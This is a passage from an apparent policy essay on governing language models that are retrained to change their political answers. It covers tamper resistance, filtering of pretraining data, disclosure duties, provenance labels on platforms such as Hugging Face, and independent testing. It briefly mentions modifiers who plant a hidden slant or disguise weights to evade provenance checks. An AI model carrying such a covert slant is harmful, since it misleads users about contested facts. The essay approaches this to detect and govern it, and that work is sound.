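Better tamper resistance might not benefit users, because the original developer decides what to protect. OpenAI might use it to keep a model from helping with weapons, but Alibaba could use it to keep Qwen from discussing Tiananmen, and foreign modifiers would then be unable to remove the restriction. A method that protected only refusals of dangerous requests would avoid this problem. Frank found that political and safety refusals follow nearly separate directions in most of the models he compared, which suggests that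 such a method might be possible. But someone would have to persuade Chinese developers to use it and leave the political restrictions unprotected.

Removing material before training works better than adding a defence afterwards, according to Casper and colleagues. Filtering out a whole field of science can leave a model durably ignorant of it, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity has not had the same lasting effect. A government that wanted its account of history to survive retraining might therefore do best to keep other accounts out of the pretraining text. Anyone modifying the model would then have to supply the missing facts. Users could also give the model documents, since filtered models can still answer from text they are given.

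### What disclosure, labels and testing could add

Since nobody can reliably prevent changes, rules can achieve more by making them visible. The AI Act already includes a duty to document a modification and the new data behind it, but the compute threshold keeps that duty from applying. The EU could instead apply it to anyone who commercially releases a model they altered to change its political or moral answers. The duty would then depend on the modifier's purpose, which companies such as Hirundo and Lazarus AI already advertise.

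A useful disclosure would identify the original model and who or what wrote the new answers. It would include a good sample of those answers, the test questions, and the results in each language tested. Nous already publishes most of this. Companies that treat their method as a trade secret could still comply, because a reader can judge the political line from the answers without knowing how the company changed the weights.

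Someone who plants a hidden slant in a model won't disclose it. Disclosures can also contain careless mistakes, as Microsoft's conflicting accounts of its training data show. A duty to disclose would still help in dishonest cases, because proving that a company left a dataset off a form is easier than proving that its model is biased.

Labels on hosting sites would reach users who never read a model card. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Working out the ancestry of every model on the site would take millions of comparisons with current methods, but checking whether two models are related takes little computation. If uploaders had to name the original model, the site would need only one comparison per upload, or about 200 a day for models based on Qwen at the rate Hugging Face reported in August.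 It could then label the stated origin as confirmed or unconfirmed.

Such a label would have exposed Rakuten's use of DeepSeek sooner if Rakuten had named another model or none. It would be less reliable for merged models, which combine several parents, and for models whose uploaders disguise the weights. It also couldn't show that a model is neutral. A site could record that a modifier changed a model's answers on Chinese politics and link to the test results, but it shouldn't award a badge for being unbiased, because it would have to choose whose definition of bias to use.

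A stronger label would prove how a model was trained. Cryptographic methods can in principle show that a training run used certain data and left out other data, which a signature on the finished file cannot do. Casper and colleagues say these methods still require too much computation for large models. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens takes far less computation than pretraining, so political retraining might be one of the first practical uses, but nobody appears to have tried the methods on it.

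Of these measures, only independent testing checks a model's answers. No organisation can test every altered model, so testers would have to start with the most widely used ones and those that governments buy. Hacker and Holweg propose joint testing of original and modified models, and a public database that records both. Government agencies could pay for this, but they shouldn't choose all the questions. A Chinese regulator already checks whether models' answers uphold the state's values, and an American or European one would face pressure to do something similar.

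Deployers are best placed to test the version that people use. The bank in the example writes the system prompt, knows which languages its customers speak and can see which questions they ask. Before launch, it could put 200 of those questions to both the original and the altered model and read the answers that differ. Since July 2026, the EU has also allowed companies to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This could help a deployer check whether its chatbot gives conservative and progressive customers different facts.
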